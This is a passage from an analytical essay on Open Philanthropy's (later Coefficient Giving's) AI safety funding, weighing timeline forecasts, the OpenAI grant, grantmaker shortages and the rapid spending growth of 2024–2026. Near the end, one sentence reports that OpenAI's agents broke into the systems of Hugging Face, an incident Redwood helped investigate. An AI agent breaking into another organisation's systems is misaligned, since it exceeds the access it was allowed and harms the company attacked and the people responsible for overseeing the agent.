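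The evidence goes against Yudkowsky on ruin. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. In the 2025 discussion he confirmed that this had been his view for most of the period. Karnofsky oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, so the person in charge did not share Carlsmith's 5% estimate. When Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people in the field in 2021, four Open Philanthropy employees put the chance that misaligned AI would drastically reduce the value of the future at 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. Muehlhauser, who directs the AI governance grants, has since written that, going by his own reasoning alone, he had thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he was less sure once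 he took other people's opinions into account.

Four survey answers and a later recollection are weak evidence. But Yudkowsky had asked for people who held such views and had power over money, and Karnofsky and Muehlhauser come close to fitting that description in their views on risk, though not on timelines.

### Whether the beliefs decided the grants

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the alignment group Redwood Research, disputed that long timelines had controlled the funding. He wrote that many of Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could do the most good in worlds where AI came early and was hard to align. He thought most of the AI safety money had been aimed at worlds with timelines shorter than Yudkowsky's figure of thirty years and risk higher than his figure of 10%. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the 10% chance of AI within twenty years was an important reason for giving the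 cause such high priority.

A funder can think early AI is unlikely and still plan mostly for it. Suppose the chance of early AI is 10%, and a grant does nine times as much good if AI comes early as if it comes late. Early AI accounts for 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 units of expected benefit, and late AI for 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units, so half of the grant's expected value comes from the unlikely case. Dewey described this way of judging grants in 2017, long before anyone had a reason to defend it against Yudkowsky's criticism.

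Cotra's own comments complicate the defence. In a public question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2021, someone asked her about the gap between a median timeline of 2032 and one of 2050. She agreed that it was a big deal and said it would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. Staff were working on projects that might persuade them of much shorter timelines.

Cotra and Shlegeris can both be right. A staff member choosing between two alignment grants may favour the one that helps if AI comes early, whatever the median forecast for its arrival. The median matters much more when the organisation decides how to divide its money between AI and chicken welfare, malaria or the distant future. Shah made only the narrower claim that the beliefs had little effect on grants for technical research.

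Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He doubted that the field would have been worse off without Open Philanthropy, and repeated that papers written "just in case" tend to do net harm. Shlegeris asked whether the facts he had offered were therefore not the ones Yudkowsky's view depended on. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky had first asked who controlled the money and was now arguing that the money had done harm whoever controlled it. But Shlegeris acknowledged that he had given evidence for only some of his claims. Settling the point would require going through the grants to find those that made sense only if AI came early, which nobody in the discussion did.

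### Forecasts close at hand

A critic who calls the funder's beliefs unreasonable has to show that better ones were available. Some of the best evidence for this came from people defending themselves. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Ord described an exercise he ran in 2017 with well-known FHI staff. Each drew a curve showing the chance of AGI by each year, without seeing anyone else's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, which was then 17 years away. Ord's own answer was also 2034.

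MacAskill remembered 2017 as the year of the "Great AI Timelines Scare". A couple of leading safety researchers were arguing that AGI might be five years away. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected it in ten to twenty years. MacAskill admitted that his own timelines had been wrong, but he didn't think he should be treated as representative of everyone in Oxford.

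Ord's figures largely clear FHI of the charge about timelines, but they make Open Philanthropy's position harder to defend. Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant to FHI in the same year, and although Ord's curves had not been published, it knew the people who drew them. Under the simple spending rule, a 17-year median means spending 4.1% of the fund each year. With 12% of a $10 billion fortune reserved for AI, that is $49 million a year, compared with $28 million on Cotra's median and the $19–27 million a year that Open Philanthropy committed on average. A funder that had adopted FHI's estimate in 2017 would have had a reason to spend about twice as much as Open Philanthropy did.

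Open Philanthropy may also have privately expected AI sooner than its published views suggested. MacAskill had the impression that people around the funder generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Another participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy because they feared that outsiders would hear only that AI was important and rush to join in. Nobody can check this account. If it is accurate, it weakens the claim that long timelines determined the grants but strengthens the claim that the public heard the wrong message.

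Cotra's published method could give dates other than 2050 if users changed the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, recalled going through her spreadsheet, entering values he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that people start with an intuition and then look for numbers to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Karnofsky now thinks Kokotajlo was more correct than Karnofsky himself was in an exchange they had at the time.

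Karnofsky added that he knew of very few people who had contradicted him with equally specific forecasts that now look better. He found Yudkowsky's statements vague. One participant tried to infer a forecast from them. In 2017 Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which would be in 2028. The participant read these as a median of 2028–2030, and thought Yudkowsky would prove more accurate than Cotra if AI capable of replacing humanity arrived before 2037, which the participant considered about 55% likely. Yudkowsky answered that his position had been "I don't know", and that he had said Cotra's dates were too late only because people insisted that he say which way they were wrong.

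A forum writer called titotal pointed out that these forecasts, of both AGI and ruin, can't be scored properly yet. Matthew Barnett, another participant, noted that Cotra's definition of transformative AI required the world economy to grow by 20–30% a year. He still thought a median around 2050 was reasonable for that, and his own was 2045. But Cotra and Karnofsky, who were responsible for the long timelines, have both moved their dates much closer, so they no longer defend the long timelines as the best estimate.

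### Whether grantees told the funder what it wanted to hear

Yudkowsky also suspected that money had distorted the research. He argued that the funder would select people who agreed with it, and that those people would know "where their bread is buttered". As an example, he cited a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records in prediction contests) who, he said, had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

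The evidence mostly contradicted the example. Another participant looked up the tournament Yudkowsky seemed to mean and found that the forecasters had given at least 5%. They had also been much less impressed by AI than Open Philanthropy was. In 2022 they predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, whereas Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. Forecasters trying to please the funder would have moved towards its numbers. Steinhardt, one of the funder's technical advisers, said that forecasts he had commissioned with Open Philanthropy's money had also badly underestimated progress. Yudkowsky suggested that the funder might secretly have wanted to hear even longer timelines than its own, but he also said he should consider it more likely that the forecasters had simply been bad at predicting AI.

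Shah remembered Open Philanthropy trying to prevent this sort of influence. While he was at CHAI, an Open Philanthropy staff member refused to tell him what the funder believed on some question, for fear that grantees would adjust their views to match, which frustrated him. He granted that researchers might have conformed anyway. He also granted that some communities deferred heavily to the funder, but he attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money.

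The dispute over MIRI's treatment is better documented. One participant had heard that academics interviewed by Open Philanthropy staff dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that the staff then worried about being associated with it. The interviews are only a rumour, but Open Philanthropy confirmed in its own write-ups that the poor review of MIRI's research and the fear of seeming to endorse the organisation both helped to keep the 2016 grant small. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, so he has a stake in how people judge that decision.

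### From beliefs to sums

In his post, Yudkowsky criticizes what Open Philanthropy believed and how its prestige affected everyone else. He doesn't name a sum it should have spent, and he thinks some of its spending made things worse. A funder that shared his beliefs might have given the same amount to different people, or paid for public warnings instead of papers.

The concessions about timelines strengthen the last step of the five-step argument, because people the funder knew had shorter forecasts in 2017. They also suggest why the funder could sincerely rank AI as a grave risk and still spend modestly on it. But they don't support the claim that the field could have used more money well, and Yudkowsky's low opinion of the papers counts against it. Shah didn't remember many projects in 2020 that needed only funding to warn the public about short timelines or high risk.

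Karnofsky's reply addressed the amount of spending more directly. He said that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a share and how to limit the risk, but not the full range of its future prices. On this view, good decisions can follow from mediocre forecasts. He also recalled that people with short timelines had wanted the funder to maximise its spending and finance anything that could plausibly absorb the money. He didn't wish he had listened to them, even assuming AGI was a year away. He thought many of them would have put too little into policy.

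His defence works against the demand as he described it, but less well against narrower requests, such as closing more of MIRI's funding gap in 2016 or promising CHAI more money if it grew. Neither would have required spending money for the sake of spending it. Karnofsky acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had made bad decisions and said critics would do better to identify them.

Critics who do argue about speed are mostly concerned with later years. After Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked why a discussion of spending down the capital considered periods of 20 and 50 years, and suggested five to ten years for the AI portfolio. Ignoring investment returns, that means spending 10–20% a year instead of 2–5%. Habryka complains that from about 2023 Moskovitz's worries about his reputation kept Open Philanthropy from funding some work, including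 some policy work on the political right. Muehlhauser replied that other donors had millions of dollars, and maybe tens of millions, available for such work, and that his team had found few projects good enough. This is the same disagreement as in 2016 about how much money the field could usefully absorb, although the field was now much larger.

### The charge that the money did harm

Another group of critics thinks Open Philanthropy's worst mistake was giving money to OpenAI. Yudkowsky has said that the launch of OpenAI wrecked humanity's chances of survival, and some critics think anyone who helped the company shares the blame. However, OpenAI launched more than a year before the grant.

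Karnofsky defended the grant to OpenAI in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, recorded after ChatGPT came out. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad, other things being equal. But he thought that without OpenAI, a similar company would probably have taken its place and cared less about the risks. The grant had also given his organisation a part in OpenAI's early decisions, which he considered separate from helping the company grow. He ranked the grant among neither the best nor the worst his organisation had made.

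Karnofsky's family had a financial interest in the answer. He has disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns equity in OpenAI and Anthropic. They were already engaged at the time of the grant. He has said he doesn't mean to dismiss the conflict of interest.

Forum readers tried to weigh the speed-up against the influence. One suggested that it would be well worth making the race 0.001% faster to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Another thought that even a 0.1% speed-up might outweigh the 5% gain in focus, but was so unsure that a decent argument could have changed their mind. If advanced AI was twenty years away in 2017, a 0.1% speed-up would bring it about a week closer.

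The money was probably the smaller part of any harm. The same defender guessed that people motivated by AI risk who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and that the $30 million had added very little to this. That speedup is far larger than either Christiano or Habryka had estimated for ChatGPT. The defender still thought the grant had been good for the world, because the board seat had brought influence over OpenAI and more emphasis on alignment there. The defender also noted that most of those people did not work at OpenAI because of the grant. A critic can answer that the grant made working there respectable among people who worried about AI, though nobody has measured how many joined for that reason.

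The influence was hard to keep. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment research over four years, and one reader took this as a sign that the grant had worked. Another replied that computing for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate it would grow 311-fold in four years, so a fifth of the 2023 total would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 total. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left, including Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee.

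If these critics are right, Open Philanthropy spent $30 million too much on AI. That grant was about a quarter of its known AI commitments for 2015–2020. Without it, the total for reducing risk is even smaller, so someone can believe both that Open Philanthropy gave too little to alignment and that its second-largest AI grant was a mistake. Anyone who believes both has to explain why the same staff would have chosen better with a bigger budget.

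### The complaint about the grantmakers

One answer is that Open Philanthropy should have hired different staff. In 2025 the person who had built up the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy group, went through the public profiles of AI safety grantmakers at five funders: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. None of the grantmakers appeared to have worked as a grantmaker at a foundation outside effective altruism.

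The critic had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, using a written scoring sheet. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised, three for getting its clients health insurance and two for raising their incomes. Where results were hard to count, independent judges rated each application and the organisers averaged their ratings. Applicants knew the rules beforehand and could see everyone's scores afterwards. The critic wanted AI safety funders to score applications too, though they could overrule a score if they explained why in writing. The critic argued that these funders mostly had no such system for policy grants, so their staff could favour projects that felt familiar. CAIP had never learned what its donors expected it to achieve with about $2 million.

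Scoring sheets work best where results are easy to count, and the critic conceded that AI policy offers very little feedback of that kind. A malaria charity can check whether fewer people fall ill, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. Grantees scored on meetings with officials or press mentions might only learn to get more of them.

The complaint also doesn't fit the years before 2020 well. The 2015 grant round and Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI both drew on outside experts, and the decisions were slow and heavily documented. Experienced grantmakers from other foundations might have run more open competitions and answered applicants faster, which could have brought in researchers the funder's advisers didn't know. They would still have needed someone to judge which alignment research was good.

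## 2024–2026: What the funder admitted and how fast its spending then grew

Open Philanthropy's staff have also complained about its grantmaking, though mostly about how few grantmakers it had. In spring 2024, a reader in the forum discussion of Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* estimated that it had spent at most $150 million on AI risk over the past year. That was under 1% of the $20 billion or more that the reader thought it could eventually give, at a time when many forecasters expected transformative AI within ten years. An employee replied that the main reason it wasn't spending more, "at least for now", was "lack of staff capacity".

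Similar admissions followed over the next two years.

| When | Who | What they conceded | Years concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | An employee, replying on the forum | Too few staff to spend more on AI safety | About 2023–2024 |
| Around the end of 2024 | Favaloro | Too little capacity to make technical grants | The previous "year or two" |
| March 2025 | Berger | Technical spending in 2024 was "too slow" | 2024 and an unspecified time before it |
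| October 2025 | Coefficient Giving, under its old name | Slow to act on the rising value of technical research | The same years |
| March 2026 | Berger, in his letter for Coefficient Giving | A "slow start" on technical research; people with short timelines had predicted better than he had | 2024; 2025 and early 2026 |

Berger's admission of March 2025 is the most detailed. Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, and he thought it should have expanded this work sooner and more aggressively. He gave two main reasons why it hadn't. First, it had struggled to hire qualified senior people. Cotra had been managing the technical grants but decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI progress, and Favaloro took over late that year after a search for an experienced outsider failed. Second, the organisation had been disappointed by what earlier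 technical grants achieved. Berger thought it had been too slow to notice that better AI systems were making such research more productive.

He didn't say how much sooner, but his explanation doesn't support extending the admission back to 2017, as a critic might. Language models good enough to change what safety researchers could test arrived in 2020 at the earliest, so nobody could have been slow to react to them before then. The hiring trouble could be older, since Open Philanthropy had also found it hard to recruit in 2018.

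The disappointment is better evidence about the years before 2020 than the admission is. If the funder's early technical grants achieved little, more grants of the same kind would probably have achieved little too, which counts against the critics' claim that the field could have used more money well. But Berger didn't name the grants, and some of them may date from 2021–2023. Critics can also argue that the results were disappointing because the funder chose its grants badly.

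Berger also admitted a failing on information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft. Open Philanthropy had recognised early that this was important, he wrote, but nobody on its staff had clearly been responsible for it "in recent years". This is close to the critics' accusation, because the funder failed to act on something it already believed. He hadn't predicted the scale of the organised opposition that safety advocates met in 2024, the year California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, and he wondered whether they could have prepared better for it.

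### What insiders have said about the years before 2020

In the same review, Berger quoted Karnofsky's 2016 forecast and wrote that this view and the field-building that went with it now seemed "very prescient". A funder can be proud of having picked the subject and trained people and still be disappointed with the research.

Some insiders have admitted early mistakes, mostly in what they believed. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he hoped to recognise a cause like AI safety faster next time, and accepted in 2025 that his earlier timelines might count as bad. MacAskill has said that his 2017 timelines were wrong. In a footnote, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that some of the organisation's early views on AI progress had felt radical but now seemed "accurate or even conservative". They meant this mainly as praise, but a conservative forecast put transformative AI too late.

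In his 2026 letter, Berger added that he had at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In 2014 he ranked it third among catastrophic risks. He spent most of the following years on American policy and global health, so his doubts probably didn't delay particular AI grants. But they show that not everyone senior at Open Philanthropy was convinced by the case for AI, and those who weren't managed the causes that AI competed with for money.

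None of these statements specifies a larger sum that Open Philanthropy should have spent before 2020, or a project it should have funded by then. Some of those involved may still regret the early budget. People seldom express such regrets in annual letters or appeals to donors, and Moskovitz and Tuna, who provided the money, wrote none of these statements.

Berger says that the early grants felt highly speculative, that talent and strategic clarity were scarce, and that the money went mainly to training and new research centres. The record fits that last claim only because of CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Training and new centres received 58% of the known commitments for 2015–2020, but most of that went to CSET. The rest, about $12 million or a tenth of all known commitments, went to CHAI, the fellowships and MIRI's retraining programme. If training was the best use of early money, as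 Berger's letter suggests, Open Philanthropy could have funded much more of it.

### Who gains from each version

Berger's admission about 2024 is fairly credible because it reflects badly on him. He was running the organisation by then, while Karnofsky had overseen its AI work in the years Berger praises.

The admission was also useful to Open Philanthropy, though. It wrote the October 2025 post to attract donors who could give at least $250,000 a year. It cited its slowness as a reason to have other funders who could correct its blind spots, and mentioned one fund that had supported technical research in the meantime. It also wrote that it could usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grants. An organisation advising new donors benefits from having been right early about AI, and loses little by admitting to a recent hiring problem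 that it is already fixing. It would lose more by admitting that it had misjudged for five years how much money the field could use, since new donors would be relying on it to judge that.

A great deal of money may depend on this reputation. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Berger expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic went public in November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that the company had pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs.

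Berger disclosed in the 2026 letter that his wife had joined MATS, his best example of an early success, as a research manager in December 2025. She joined long after the first grant, but the connection is a reason to want evidence about MATS from people outside both organisations.

The people asking for more spending also have a stake in it. The reader who called the 2024 budget far too conservative volunteered that this view might be biased by working on AI risk and having career prospects that overlapped with Open Philanthropy's funding. Many people who know the field well enough to judge its needs could also receive the money.

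### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Open Philanthropy's AI giving more than doubled in 2025. Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, gave the broadest totals in September 2026, in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The table shows them beside Berger's figures for technical research alone. All figures are commitments, in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
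|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | 46 | 157 | No figure yet |
| Technical research, security and field-building together | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 expected |
| Difference between the two rows | 122 | 194 | – |
| Biosecurity, for comparison | 30 | 65 | Over 150 by September |

The published figures for 2024 differ mostly because they measure different things. Berger first reported roughly $50 million for technical research and a year later $46 million, so the earlier number was probably rounded or provisional. About $25 million of this went to tests of what AI agents can do. Oehlsen's $168 million also covers security and field-building. She didn't mention policy grants, so the full total for AI may have been higher. On Oehlsen's consistent measure, the $1 billion expected for 2026 is about six times the 2024 figure. Comparing it with Berger's $46 million would overstate the growth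 as more than twentyfold.

Spending on technical research grew 3.4-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the rest of Oehlsen's total grew 1.6-fold. About three-fifths of the increase went to technical research, which Berger had said was growing too slowly. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The August total was more than twice the upper estimate for all of Open Philanthropy's AI commitments in 2015–2020.

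As with CSET in 2019, some of these commitments cover several years of work. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years, which Oehlsen called more than double its support for the previous four years. Epoch's annual support would therefore rise from less than $8.5 million to about $23 million.

The largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported the award in July, a month after the organisation's founding. The $160 million equals the upper estimate of Open Philanthropy's total commitments to AI risk from 2015 to 2020. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes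 and how much computing power the group needs. A grant structured this way would have suited CHAI in 2016, when Stuart Russell had a plan for growth but did not yet have the staff.

Some of the increase reflects faster giving by Good Ventures in general, rather than a correction of past mistakes about AI. In 2024, Open Philanthropy directed $87 million to the charities GiveWell recommends, and Reid put the 2026 commitment at $1 billion. That is more than an elevenfold increase, compared with about sixfold for AI. One reason Reid gave was that other donors will probably have much more to give in the coming years, so Good Ventures wants to build up projects that they can fund later. Oehlsen gave the same reason for AI.

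Money had been tighter just before this. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy reported that its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered half of the loss, leaving them a quarter below their peak. FTX's collapse had also left a funding gap that other funders had to consider. Berger didn't list either among his main reasons for the slow technical spending in 2024, though both must have made rapid expansion harder to plan.

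### Whether the funder could have changed its procedures sooner

If a shortage of staff and slow procedures caused the low spending, critics can ask why Open Philanthropy didn't fix them years earlier. Much of what it changed in 2025 and 2026 was simple. In 2025 it published a detailed call for proposals in technical safety and changed how it approved the resulting grants. The technical team made more than 200 grants that year, averaging less than $800,000. Open Philanthropy had known since the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round that an open call could attract hundreds of applicants.

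In 2026 the funder also shortened its investigations and let staff closer to each grant decide. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Oehlsen gave the example of an initial $10 million to help the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder approved it 12 days after the first conversation. Resolution's grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

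Bigger grants let the same number of people move more money. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. In the 2024 discussion, a reader had pointed out that a funder short of staff could give away more dollars per hour of staff time, and Coefficient Giving later did so. The employee's answer about staff capacity was therefore incomplete, because spending also depended on how long grantmakers took over each grant and how large they were willing to make it.

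But the fast decisions of 2026 depended partly on knowledge that funders didn't have in 2016. By then, Irving had a long record in the field, and Redwood had produced research that other groups were building on. Even after its long review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy was unsure who was qualified to judge the research, and cutting a layer of approval wouldn't have resolved that uncertainty. A more relaxed procedure in 2016 would have helped most with small, low-risk grants, such as those for doctoral stipends and career changes.

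The shortage of grantmakers also outlasted the reforms. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently written by Muehlhauser. He expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly over $100 million. He wrote that if the organisation hired one person fewer, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned.

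A reader who sometimes chooses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. The reader could name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million, including MATS and METR, a group that tests AI systems. The fund's temporary grantmakers look into the options for a month or two, then use common sense to give millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The reader argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

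Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation could have a funding gap for several reasons. It might want other donors so that it doesn't depend on one. It might be able to do some good with more money, but less than the money could do elsewhere. It might have grown since its last grant, or be waiting for staff to review it. He added that the new employees would spend much of their time finding founders for organisations that didn't exist yet, which takes far longer than answering applications.

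In his last two reasons, he partly concedes the reader's point. If a group that deserves more money is waiting for a reviewer, a quicker and rougher decision might be better than none. His point about founders is stronger, because temporary grantmakers can't easily create an organisation in a month. Open Philanthropy faced the same choice before 2020, when there were far fewer organisations to fund. Berger wrote in 2026 that creating new grantees takes much more work per dollar at first but can bring greater benefits later. Before 2020, Open Philanthropy had done this on a large scale only with CSET.

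Muehlhauser also disputed that grantmakers need years of experience. He had hired several people who were just out of university, in graduate school or recently out of it, and within 18 months they had moved a lot of money and helped to set strategy. Another commenter replied that all of them had gone to Harvard or Oxford. If able graduates could learn the job that quickly, Open Philanthropy could probably have trained more of them in 2017. It would still have needed managers, and Muehlhauser said that a shortage of experienced managers still limits how many junior people he can take on.

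In his March 2026 letter, Berger hoped for growth in AI giving but warned that it might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time building new organisations. By May his colleague expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, and Oehlsen's September figure was nearly three times the 2025 total. If the funder could be this unsure of its own capacity over the next nine months, its statements around 2017 that there was little to fund are weak evidence of what a determined search would have found.

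### What had changed by 2025

The other explanation for the growth is that there was much more good work to fund. Berger wrote that by early 2025 the main obstacles to technical progress were shortages of money and people, no longer a lack of useful research directions. In his review of 2024 he had explained that AI systems were becoming capable enough for researchers to test specific predictions about dangerous behaviour and try out remedies.

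Some evidence from outside the funder supports this explanation. Christiano expected debate between AI systems to become useful with much smaller models than it turned out to need, and more money in 2018 could not have produced the larger ones. But research on human feedback and the interpretability of image networks was possible earlier, so the explanation covers only part of technical research.

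Public concern had also grown. According to the October 2025 post, AI progress increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety and the political appetite for related work. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and many leading researchers signed it. Other grantees contributed to the British government's AI Safety Summit that year. A donor could have funded campaigns in 2017, but few officials would have wanted advice on language models then.

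Earlier grants had produced some of the people who could now use the money. This weakens the defence that the opportunities were simply new, because a funder that had trained more people before 2020 would have had more opportunities afterwards. One way to estimate how many is from the growth of MATS, which by Berger's account went from five fellows, after a first grant in 2019, to more than 100 people a year by 2024. If it grew at a steady rate, about 1.8-fold a year, the yearly classes would have had about 5, 9, 17, 30, 55 and 100 people, or 216 in all.

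If a funder had started the same programme in 2016 and it had grown at the same rate, all 216 people would have finished by the end of 2021, instead of 31. That is 185 more people, nearly twice the number of technical safety researchers Todd counted in 2022. MATS reports that most of its alumni stay in the field, so most of the 185 might have too.

The real gain would have been smaller than estimated. MATS depends on experienced mentors, and the field had only about 30 technical researchers in 2017. MATS now accepts 4–7% of applicants. At that rate, a class of 100 would require 1,400 to 2,500 applications, and nobody knows how many capable people would have applied before ChatGPT. If the first class came in 2021, as Open Philanthropy's grant records suggest, even more of the growth followed ChatGPT. But even a quarter of the estimated gain would have been about 46 people, in a field that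 had around 50 technical researchers in 2020.

### What a later dollar buys

Donors in 2026 may be able to fund alignment research done by AI, which no donor could have bought in 2017. Resolution plans to spend much of its grant on this. It argues that the most advanced AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical questions, and it will pay for computing so that they can work alongside its researchers. It doesn't plan to train large models itself.

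When Resolution announced the grant, it had not yet shown that this works. If it does, computing could replace some skilled labour in alignment research, most easily on problems where researchers can check the results.

The harder problem is supervising systems whose work people can't check, where an agent can't simply try many methods and keep the one with the best score. If automated research extends to such problems, a dollar saved in 2017 and spent on that research now could achieve much more than it would have in 2017. Automated research would also ease the shortage of supervisors that limited how much money the field could use in 2016. People would still have to choose the problems and judge the results, and early spending trains people to do that.

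Human researchers, on the other hand, have become more expensive. Berger wrote that some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies. Coefficient Giving was considering raising its own staff's pay and expected to help grantees raise theirs. Resolution pays much more than nonprofits and universities usually do. At the $300,000 a year per researcher that Farquhar assumed for company laboratories in 2016, Resolution's guaranteed $108 million would buy 360 researcher-years, but it will buy far fewer because of higher salaries and large computing bills.

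In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspected that both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI. If he is right, their savings will have grown most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work is most urgent. That is an argument for having waited. But it also means their wealth could fall sharply if AI companies lose value. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed at least that much. Another suggested that a crash might not matter so much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

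Stan was also concerned that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. In 2026 OpenAI brought in Redwood, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient Giving supplies much of Redwood's money. If the next wave of donations comes from shares in AI companies, a fall in share prices could leave groups like Redwood short of money. Donors in 2017 could have funded more capacity for independent scrutiny with wealth that depended less on AI.

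Oehlsen's reason for spending quickly in 2026 also applies to the earlier years. "Organizations need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans," she wrote, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. The field needed that time even more in 2016, when it had hardly any organisations to expand. She also thought most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI was a long way off. She didn't compare the benefit of giving early with investment returns. At 10% a year, a dollar grows to $1.21 in two years, so giving it now is better only if the head start is worth more than the extra 21 cents.
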